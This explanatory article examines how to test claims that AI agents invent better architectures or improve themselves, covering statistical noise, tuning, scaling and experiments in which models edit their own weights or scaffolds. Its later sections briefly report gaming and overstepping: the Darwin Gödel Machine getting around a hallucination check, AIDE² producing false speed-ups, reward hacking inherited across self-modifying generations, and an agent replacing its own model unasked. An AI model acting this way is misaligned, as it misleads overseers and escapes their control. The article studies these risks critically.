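A new architecture has no correct output to match, so researchers train the old and new designs under the same conditions and compare them. The new network may still score better because of luck, more careful tuning, or an advantage that exists only in small networks. Even a real gain may come from a design that the agent remembered, which is little evidence of what it could invent.

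### How designs by people have fared

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of experiment on more than 40 published changes to the transformer. They rebuilt the changes in one codebase and compared them with an ordinary transformer of 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, added parameters or computation, or came from the codebase the team was using. To check for mistakes in its versions, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

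One of the failures, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search that started with the original transformer. Its final loss was slightly worse than the ordinary network's (1.863 against 1.838). It scored higher on a test of language understanding (73.67 against 71.66) but far lower on summarising articles (10.76 against 17.78).

Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger networks in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 19 modified networks of 1.2 billion parameters and averaged each one's accuracy over 12 tests. Six beat the baseline by more than twice the usual variation between runs. Two of these gains held up after a correction for the number of comparisons: Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps. At 3 billion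 parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts.

That leaves one change out of 19. The team picked the 19 to cover the main kinds of change, so this isn't a success rate for new ideas in general. Real improvements do last. Two changes that helped in 2021, the SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalisation, are now part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline.

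Loss alone can also mislead. One design replaced softmax with a function that scores each token separately. Its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 percentage points lower. A search that ranks designs by loss would have placed it close to the baseline.

### Chance

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the *seed* determines both, so two runs of the same design with different seeds end with slightly different losses. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), five runs of one small network, identical except for their starting weights, reached perplexities between 13.79 and 13.90. The run quoted in the paper's earlier experiments was the worst of the five, so the choice of seed can make a design look worse than it is, as well as better.

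Larger networks and longer training reduce this variation. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.0027 in loss for a network with 50 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives 0.0082 for a larger network trained on only 200 million tokens. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

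Repeating the runs reduces the noise, but slowly. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). With σ at 0.0027 and one run per design, that is 0.0038, so a gain of 0.003 could easily be chance. With eight runs per design, it falls to 0.00135, and the same gain is more than two standard deviations. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports that the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, requires each record to hold as an average over eight seeds.

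Agents often draw conclusions from much less evidence. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of agents working on the speedrun. Only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements really beat the best result so far. Rerunning an unchanged configuration moved the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real.

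Choosing the best of many candidates makes luck a much larger problem. Xu and colleagues ran 1,773 experiments in ASI-Arch. Suppose that 1,800 designs are all equally good, each has one run, and their scores differ only by luck and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one design scores less than z standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 1,800 do so is Φ(z)¹⁸⁰⁰, which gives these results:

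| Standard deviations above average | Chance that one given design exceeds it | Chance that at least one of 1,800 does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 91% |
| 3.4 | 0.034% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 6% |

If such a search were repeated many times, the winner would score on average about 3.4 standard deviations better than the mean, even though it is no better than the other candidates. (A common shortcut, √(2 ln K) for K candidates, gives 3.9, which is too high.) For the two standard deviations given earlier, luck alone would lower the winner's loss by about 0.009 or 0.028.

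In practice, candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the standard formula for that part. If the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of s, and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of e, the real share of the lead is s²/(s² + e²). Half of the lead should disappear in a new test when e equals s, and 80% when e is twice s.

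Their own experiments used language models that rewrote their instructions, not their architectures, but the selection problem is the same. When the models repeatedly used the same 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed this bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

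It is less clear that a search should accept fewer changes along the way. In *PACE* (2026), 72% to 100% of the changes agents made to themselves under a keep-if-better rule were false improvements, while statistical tests let through fewer than one change per run. But none of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tried beat keep-if-better over a whole run. A search can apparently accept many bad changes and still work, as long as its final result is given a fresh test.

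A fresh test of an architecture requires new training runs with new seeds, scored on data the search never used. Yu and colleagues followed most of this procedure with EvoTreeNAD. They chose three finalists using only the data set aside for the search, trained them again from scratch, and then scored them on the official test images.

A fresh test of several finalists still needs a correction for how many are tested. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by 19.

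Softpick passed that correction when Zhao and colleagues treated the variation between baseline runs as known, but they had estimated it from only three runs. Comparing three Softpick runs directly with those three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053 (the probability of a gap at least this large if the designs were equally good). The correction multiplies this by 19, giving 0.10, which would not pass. Softpick was the only change to pass every stage, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The gain may well be real, since Softpick also beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters.

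### Tuning

A researcher might try 16 combinations of settings for a new design but only one for the baseline. If the results follow a normal curve, the best of the 16 will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so the new design can beat the baseline without being better. An agent that revises its code hundreds of times may give its new design the same advantage without anyone intending it.

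One remedy is to use the same settings for every architecture, as Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both did. This favours the baseline, because people chose the usual settings while working with ordinary transformers, so a poor result for a new design is hard to interpret. For example, Moonshot uses an operator called Attention Residuals to connect the layers of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the operator lowered average accuracy by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 3 billion. It may need different settings or a much larger network, or Zhao and colleagues' version may differ from Moonshot's in an important way. Their result shows only that the operator isn't a drop-in replacement at the sizes they tested.

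The other remedy is a matched tuning budget. Researchers use the same number of training runs to find good settings for each design, search equally wide ranges, and fix the settings before the final comparison. Narang and colleagues did part of this when they tuned the Universal Transformer, which reuses one block of layers many times. Only two of the 25 configurations they tested beat their first attempt. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap to the ordinary transformer's 2.182. The improvement came partly from a slight increase in the network's size.

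Researchers can misjudge a method for years because nobody has found the right settings for it. Many thought stochastic gradient descent, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers. Later work found that the difference is small with good settings.

For an agent's design, the most informative control is to run the same agent with the same budget but not let it change the architecture. Any difference in results can then be attributed to the architecture changes, which sometimes do harm. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) reports that searching over architectures hurt results on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. The default network was probably already close to the best one for such short, regular strings, so the agent used its attempts on something that had little room to improve.

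### Scale

Whether a gain found in small networks, like those that Pepe and colleagues used in AIRA-Compose, survives in large ones depends on how the loss falls as training compute C grows. A *scaling law* describes this:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

E is the loss that remains however much compute is available, since nobody can predict text perfectly. More training can reduce the other term, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks. If b is 0.05, using ten times the compute cuts that term by about 11%.

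Suppose that a new design lowers a to a′ but has the same E and b. It reaches a certain loss with compute C′, and the old design needs C to reach the same loss. E cancels, which leaves:

a·C^(−b) = a′·C′^(−b)

(C/C′)^b = a/a′

C/C′ = (a/a′)^(1/b)

C/C′ is the compute-equivalent gain. If b is 0.05, then 1/b is 20, and cutting a by 1% gives a gain of (1/0.99)²⁰, or about 1.22. The old design would need about 22% more compute to match the new one.

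Raising a small ratio to the 20th power also magnifies errors. If the reducible part of the loss is 1.0, a single lucky run whose loss is 0.0082 too low looks like a compute-equivalent gain of 18%. The result also depends on b. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a b of 0.093 for transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and cite another estimate of 0.154. With those values, a 1% cut in reducible loss is worth about 11% or 7% more compute, so a reported gain means little without the b used to calculate it.

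When the new design has a different exponent, b′, the gain is no longer one number:

C/C′ = (a/a′)^(1/b) · C′^(b′/b − 1)

With b at 0.05 and b′ at 0.055, the last exponent is 0.1, so the gain grows by a factor of 1.26 with every tenfold increase in compute and doubles over a thousandfold increase. With b′ at 0.045, it shrinks at the same rate. A gain of 22% at the size of the test would disappear at about seven times the compute, and beyond that the new design would be worse. An experiment at a single size can't show whether the gain will grow or shrink.

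Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences in past progress. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the type of network that many language models used before 2017, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5, so its advantage grew as the networks improved. But removing four later improvements from the transformer hardly changed its exponent, which means they helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

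This result challenges a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000 and treated changes in the exponents as negligible. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 3,360 at 2023 compute levels. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between network size and amount of data. For a small training run, they estimate the total gain could be only a factor of about 20.

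The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from very small networks, so a small error in an exponent could change it a lot. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more tuning. Still, the two changes accounted for most of the gain even when the team varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another possible reason for it. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute. If so, an agent that works only with tiny networks might mostly find designs that suit tiny networks. It would also throw away any design that does worse than the baseline at small scale but better at large scale, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise.

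Their results also suggest that the total gain can't be reliably estimated by combining gains measured separately. For small networks, multiplying the benefits of the individual changes predicted an overall factor of 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9. If an agent reports 20 successful edits, all 20 therefore need to be tested together.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at every size in their estimates. Compared with LSTMs, an older design, the same series of networks appears to improve by 63% a year as compute grows. A new design may therefore beat an old one by a growing margin without improving on current ones.

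Tests at intermediate sizes are useful for rejecting designs but poor at ranking them. Seven of Zhao and colleagues' promising changes completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline. But their order changed completely. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination whose gain had not been significant at the smaller size came first. All seven were compared with a single baseline run, so an unlucky baseline run would have inflated every gain. The smallest gain was 0.9 points, more than four times the variation between runs at the smaller size, so bad luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

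There is less evidence on agents' designs. In the study of molecules, all 41 changes the agent found also worked in the other domains tested, but the networks had only about 10 million parameters, so the result does not show that the changes would work at other sizes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), 32% of the agent's ideas succeeded on a set of small photographs, but on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the agent succeeded in two of 18 attempts.

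### Recall

An agent that copies a good published design has still improved the network. But there are only so many unused good designs, and an agent that depends on them will do worse once they run out, so claims of invention need their own tests. The larger of the two ImageNet gains in that last study, from 77.65% to 77.91% accuracy, came from adapting Linformer's mechanism, which other researchers had published in 2020.

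The obvious test of novelty is a literature search, which has to compare formulas and code because agents give their designs new names. A match shows that the idea already existed, but not that the agent copied it, since people also reinvent things. Finding no match is weak evidence of novelty, because the idea may be in an obscure repository or may combine two known parts in a way that any specialist would consider routine.

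An *ablation* removes one part of a design and retrains the network to test whether that part is responsible for the gain. In Zhao and colleagues' results, a network with both a gate on its attention output and QK-Norm, an older method that normalises queries and keys, scored 0.3 points above the baseline. QK-Norm alone scored 0.5 points above it. There is therefore no sign that the gate helped, but someone who tested only the combination could have credited the gate with a gain that came from QK-Norm. If an agent's design works equally well without its new part, the gain comes from a method that was already known.

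A stronger test uses a model whose training data ended before a method was published, so the model can't have learned the method from the paper. Researchers can give the model the problem that the paper solved and see whether it finds an equally good answer, as Epoch AI did with a recent training method. The agent must have no internet access, and the developer's stated cut-off has to cover every stage of training, including the later ones. Ideas also circulate in code and blog posts before a paper comes out, so a method published a week after the cut-off is a poor choice.

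### A convincing test

A test that deals with all four explanations could work like this:

1. Before the search starts, the researchers set aside test data, choose a strong current design as the baseline and say how they will measure success, using accuracy on several tasks as well as loss.
2. They give the baseline and the new design equal tuning budgets, and fix the settings of both.
3. They choose a few finalists and train each from scratch with eight new seeds, alongside eight runs of the baseline. They report every run, including those that break down, and correct for the number of finalists.
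4. They repeat the comparison at four or more sizes that span at least a hundredfold range of compute, and fit E, a and b for both designs. Then they publish a prediction for a larger size and train both networks at that size to check it.
5. They remove the new parts one at a time, search the literature for each part that matters, and disclose the model's cut-off date and everything the agent could read.
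6. Another team repeats the main result in a different codebase, as Narang and colleagues recommended in 2021.

The repeated runs are practical at moderate sizes. One of Zhao and colleagues' runs at 1.2 billion parameters took about 16 hours on eight chips, so eight runs of each of two designs would take around 2,050 chip-hours, about a tenth of what ASI-Arch used in total. For the largest models, training even a second copy may take too much compute. For such cases, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes an estimate that needs only one run, based on how much scores vary among the run's last saved versions.

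## Experiments in which a model changes itself

Most agents that design architectures work on a separate, smaller network, but in a few experiments the system changes itself. Self-modification alone is not recursive self-improvement, a distinction that *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) explains with a coding agent. If the agent edits its own tools and then fixes more bugs, it has become more capable. The process is recursive only if those edits also make it better at the next round of editing itself.

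A direct test of whether gains compound would give the original system and the improved one the same thing to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results. If both add 5 points, the system can keep improving at a steady pace. If the original adds 5 and the improved version adds 6, the gains compound.

### A layer that DeepSeek added to itself

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that works inside a training run and can change the data, the objective, the update rule and the architecture while the network is still learning. It changes the architecture by adding *code layers*, which are small programs that it writes and inserts into the network. Ordinary training then adjusts everything around a code layer, including how much the network relies on it.

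Programs work well for tasks that follow fixed rules. A program that sorts a list uses the same steps for 5 numbers or 50, while a network often learns a shortcut that works only on list lengths it saw in training. But a large body of text has too many statistical patterns for anyone to write out as a program, so the network still has to learn those.

While working on Karpathy's nanochat, the agent devised a way to find where adding a program would help. doubleAI calls it the *phantom gradient*, "a measure of unmet demands". Gradients for weights can't show that a part is missing, because they exist only for weights already in the network. But training also produces gradients for the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and these show how a hidden state would have to change to reduce the error. A simplified example (not doubleAI's formula) shows how such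 a measure could rank programs. Suppose the error would fall fastest if a hidden state moved in the direction (2, −1), and no existing layer produces this movement. A program that adds (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, and one that adds (0, 1) scores −1, so the first is the better candidate. doubleAI's agent ranks its candidate programs against the unmet demand and adds the best one to the network.

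The largest reported gain is on CLRS-Text, a benchmark that presents classical algorithms as text. A transformer trained on certain input sizes failed on the sizes in between, even when doubleAI trained it for twice as long. Code layers raised accuracy on the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. However, a model that writes code has probably seen these algorithms many times, since textbooks describe them. The agent may have supplied the missing rule from memory instead of finding a generally better architecture. Running the same programs without the network would help to determine which happened.

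doubleAI also found that layers added during training behave differently from the same layers put in at the start. This makes the results harder to check, because training the finished design from scratch may not reproduce them. Researchers would have to repeat the whole sequence of changes at the right moments.

In another experiment, unlike the previous ones, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the network being changed. It changed its own architecture, in the strict sense, by adding a code layer that reads its hidden states. With this layer, its accuracy on two mathematics contests, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, rose from 64% to 71%.

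The 64% is oddly low. LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Flash on AIME 2026* gives the earlier V4-Flash 96.7% on AIME alone, or 29 of the 30 problems. If V4.1-Flash did equally well there and the two contests counted equally, it would have scored only about 31% on HMMT. More likely, doubleAI limited how long the model could reason, which can greatly affect scores. According to *Benchmarks*, a reference page on the V4 models, the larger V4-Pro scored 9.2 on one set of hard mathematics problems without extended reasoning and 90.2 with the maximum. doubleAI's summary doesn't state the reasoning setting for its two scores, so a limit is only a guess. If the guess is right, letting the model reason longer might have gained much more than seven points, although each answer would have cost more to produce.

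The contests are also small. If doubleAI used 30 problems from each, a seven-point gain is about four problems. With one attempt per problem, a score of 64% on 60 problems has a standard error of about six points, so the gain would be weak evidence of improvement unless the model attempted each problem many times.

A contest score doesn't measure how well a model designs code layers. To test whether the gain compounds, researchers would have to have the modified DeepSeek and the original each design a new layer with the same budget. The modified model's layer would have to help more than the original's to show compounding.

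### A 27B model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to get better at competition mathematics. In each turn, the model can run Python code that reads or replaces weights, answer practice problems with and without its edit, or read its own hidden states. It can run itself up to 20 times per session, and a single run can produce hundreds of answers. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, so the model has to choose every change by reasoning. Its edits affect only these test runs, and the model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights.

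Fan and colleagues closely follow one session that began with 256 practice problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the problems, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that its problem was failing to stop.

The model then compared its hidden states on answers that finished and answers that didn't. The two groups differed most in the late layers, so it tried to weaken the difference there, first in layer 56 of 64 and then in layer 48. In its tests, these edits mostly did harm; in one, the edit corrected one wrong answer and spoiled six right ones. After eight runs without success, the model guessed that the habit behind the unfinished answers might start earlier in the network, and moved to layer 8.

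There it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u. It removed 5% of that direction from the two matrices W through which the layer writes its output:

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

The edit shrinks the part of a matrix's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest the same. For example, if the output is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the edited matrix gives (2.85, 4).

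The model tested this edit on 20, 30 and 39 practice problems, and accuracy rose by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. Each test included the problems from the one before, so the three results are not independent. After the model submitted the edit, Fan and colleagues tested it on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3%, with a p-value of 0.038, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

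### The 6.6-point gain and the eight sessions

The paper's main result comes from a second set of sessions with an extra safeguard. Before the model submits an edit, the software tests the edit on 256 practice problems that the model can't read and reports the result. The model then submits or withdraws the edit. It can also compare up to four edits in a single run.

In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five times. In three of the five, its own tests had already rejected everything it tried. The other two edits gained only 0.2 points in the software's check. It submitted these three:

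| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise one setting by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtract one direction, five times over, in the last layer | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raise the same setting by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The setting in sessions 1 and 8 is the time-step bias. Most of Qwen3.5's attention layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, and a higher bias makes their memory tables fade faster. According to the model, the faster fading keeps its long chains of reasoning from getting stuck.

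The 6.6-point gain in accuracy is well supported. Fan and colleagues chose the test in advance, the p-value is below 0.00001, and the 95% interval runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points. Picking the best of three edits could not explain a gain of that size. The edit seems to help the model complete solutions it could already find more than it helps it solve harder problems. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and this 7.5-point drop is close to the gain in accuracy.

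Fan and colleagues also emphasise that the model's accuracy only rose over the eight sessions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the last one without a comparison between them. The three edits happened to arrive in order of quality, which would occur by chance one time in six. The software's check couldn't have guaranteed that order, because it scored the edit from session 8 well below the one from session 2. (The check allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the final test 16,384, which may explain the disagreement.)

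The eight sessions are therefore eight attempts by the same model, so they can't show that improvements compound. To test that, the model edited in session 2 would have had to carry out session 3, and Fan and colleagues suggest such further rounds as future work. An edited model that gets stuck less often might also be a better editor, since editing also requires long reasoning, but its mathematics score doesn't establish that.

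### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because no useful edit exists. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault that they knew could be repaired. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the matrix's normal values. The copy solved none of 200 test problems, while the original solved 58.5%. They told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupted.

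The model first edited the earliest layers, without success. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model capped every weight at 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others it had flagged as possibly damaged. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%, so the model had found the fault, but its changes to healthy matrices had lowered the score.

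The repair also helped with images, although the model had tested it only on text. On six image benchmarks, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

Finding the fault took several sensible debugging steps, but the fault was unusually visible. Fan and colleagues first tried noise of 20 and 60 times the normal spread, and the model still solved about as many problems as before. Damage strong enough to break the model stood out in a simple scan for extreme values. A subtler fault, such as thousands of slightly wrong weights, would be a harder test. The undamaged model did all the reasoning, so the experiment is closer to one model repairing another than to a broken model repairing itself.

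### Smaller models and a missing control

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 2B model never made an edit. About 90% of its code failed, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model tested its edits 17 times, and each time the edited version solved nothing. It kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

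The most telling failure is the 9B model's attempt to repair a damaged copy of itself. At one point its code printed the spread of values in every matrix of the same type as the damaged one, whose spread was about eight times that of any other. The model didn't mention this and kept trying random changes.

This fits Fan and colleagues' view that the ability emerges with scale, but they ran only one complete session per task for each of the smaller models. Those models also worked with answers of up to 16,384 tokens, which made every test slow. The 27B model, too, failed to improve itself in its one complete session under that limit and withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in later sessions, where shorter answers allowed more tests. Running the 9B model under the conditions of those later sessions would show how much of the difference comes from size.

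### When a stronger model edits a weaker one

Two weeks earlier, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had reported a much larger gain from a similar method in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model about a thirtieth the size of the one Fan and colleagues used. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

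The small model had a known tendency to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the hidden states and subtracted it in two layers. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the share of MATH-500 answers reaching the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%, and that the work took 158 turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service outage to end.

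Takehi and colleagues agree that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. They also tried Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets into loops. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra could raise Gemma's score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The gain therefore depends heavily on how badly the target was failing. It was about 40 points for a model that lost 93% of its answers to the token limit, and 6.6 points for one that lost about a third. Astra also had only one session at each budget, and the results were erratic. It reached 14.1% on MATH-500 with 25 runs of the small model and 48.1% with 50.

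The job may not need a frontier model's reasoning. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, replaced the longest part of the search with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Astra had spent about 8 hours choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry's method took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights for the same effect. However, Barry had already seen Astra's solution, and working out what is wrong with a model may be the harder part.

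Astra also wrote networks from scratch. Its network for a simplified version of the game Breakout averaged 517.4 points, while one that Takehi and colleagues trained in the usual way averaged 25.3. Maier points out that Astra first devised a program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated that program into weights. The obvious comparison is with the same program run as ordinary code, and doubleAI's CLRS-Text result should be compared with ordinary code too.

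None of this changed Astra itself. A company could still use the method on its next model, as Moonshot used an early Kimi K3 to work on its kernels. But a well-trained model may have no single defect that hurts its performance as much as the loops hurt the small Qwen's.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Scaffolds are easier to edit than weights, and experiments with them have come closest to a real test of compounding. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) started with a simple coding agent, built on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its failures, proposed a change and edited its own code. The system then tested the new agent and added it to the archive if it still ran and could edit code.

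Li and colleagues collect the published results. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so its changes weren't merely fitted to one test.

The changes were practical. They let agents view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file, and produce several solutions and choose the best. The details of a change mattered a great deal. Two agents had changes meant to allow finer edits, and one reached 23.3% while the other reached 40.5%.

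The most useful comparison for judging whether improvements compound is with a version in which the agent that makes the modifications never improves. That version reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 points gained by the full system did not require a better modifier. The other 11 came only when improved agents made the changes. The full system was also better at modifying agents. Of the new agents it produced, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the version with the fixed modifier.

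This is evidence that the improved agents were better at making the next improvement. The natural reason is that an agent modifies itself by editing software, which is the skill the benchmark measures. Contest mathematics has no similar link to designing layers, so doubleAI's result gives less reason to expect each improvement to help produce the next.

But compounding in this sense doesn't mean that progress speeds up. Each agent may be a better modifier than its parent and still improve less, because the easy improvements have already been made and the frozen language model limits what any scaffold can do. People designed the procedure that chose parents and kept the archive, and the agents couldn't change it. When the researchers removed the procedure's open-ended exploration, the result fell to 23%.

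AIDE², which the start-up Weco released in July 2026, is a more recent experiment of this kind. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, one agent spent eight days rewriting another's code, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. The two periods are hard to compare because the engineers' time probably included working out what such an agent should do.

AIDE² also produced false speed-ups, and the Darwin Gödel Machine got around a check for hallucinations (made-up output). Reward hacking is especially harmful in a self-modification loop because later versions can inherit it. If the system is more likely to select high scorers as parents, an agent that cheats may have more descendants than one that does the work. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that hidden tests and private scoring prevent reward hacking better than instructions not to cheat.

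Weco claims only "Level 1" self-improvement for AIDE², and the higher levels remain unproved. The rewritten agent beat the engineers' version, which shows that it is better at its tasks. To show that the improvements compound, Weco would have to use the rewritten agent to do the next rewrite and compare it with the agent that did the first one.

An agent's scaffold also determines which language model the agent runs on. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported that an agent had replaced its own model without being asked to.

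The boldest claim of the year came that same month in *AI到底能不能自己造AI？* (2026), from 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet also known as Synced. According to its headline, someone has built an AI that can build AI. The article describes the full loop of recursive self-improvement, started by a person who asks a system for a better version of itself. To establish that, the evidence would have to cover at least two generations and show that the second system made a better successor than the first could with the same resources.

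## Telling assisted gains from autonomous ones

Few published results are autonomous from beginning to end, but in many, an AI system made some of the decisions alone. A research result depends on at least seven decisions: which problem to work on, how to measure success, which idea to try, how to implement it, which experiments to run, what the results mean, and what to adopt. A claim of autonomy is easier to check one decision at a time.

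In ASI-Arch, for example, people chose the problem and the scoring formula, while agents proposed the designs, wrote the code and ran the small experiments. Both helped interpret the results, since people decided how to test the best designs at larger sizes. No frontier developer has said that it uses any of the designs, so whether to adopt them is still an open decision.

### Who closes the loop

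Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers along two axes. One is the degree of *loop closure*: whether a person, an automatic signal that people audit, or the system alone validates an improvement. The other axis is what the system improves:

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | An agent edits its own tools | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model trains on answers it generated | 340 |
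| The evaluator | A better automatic judge of answers | 318 |
| The research process | Agents propose and run experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. Closed loops are rare in every row. A closed loop that rewrites its own evaluator would be the most consequential kind, because the system could then change what counts as an improvement. The survey covers only published work, so it misses most of what happens inside AI companies, where the most advanced loops probably are.

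A single label for a whole system can still leave unclear who made which decision. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) audits 21 systems that run research cycles with language models, and looks at three points in the loop separately. In 17 of the systems, a single number is used to select which results to keep. In 15, the only checks come from the system itself, from closely related models or from the benchmark it is trying to beat. Nineteen finish with a score or a paper but give other researchers no way to challenge or reuse the result.

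Karpathy's autoresearch received the worst rating on all three points. Its improvements to nanochat may still be real, but the evidence that they carry over to a deeper network came from a test Karpathy added outside the loop. Wang and colleagues also describe a few systems in which something external, such as a proof checker or a laboratory assay, has to confirm each result. For a new architecture, the nearest equivalent is a training run at a larger size.

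An external check can run without a person. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta research agent that never scores its own work. The system gives agents 80% of the labelled data for training, uses another 10% to guide the search, and reserves the last 10% for picking the final solution. Agents see their search scores but not the labels used to compute them. This makes the result more trustworthy, but the gain is still assisted because people chose the metric and designed the procedure.

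### Searching for a method that people had already found

The research group Epoch AI tested whether a model could come up with a good idea and carry it out when the problem and the metric were fixed (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

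The test measures the share of SDPO's gain that a new method achieves:

share = (new method − baseline) ÷ (SDPO − baseline)

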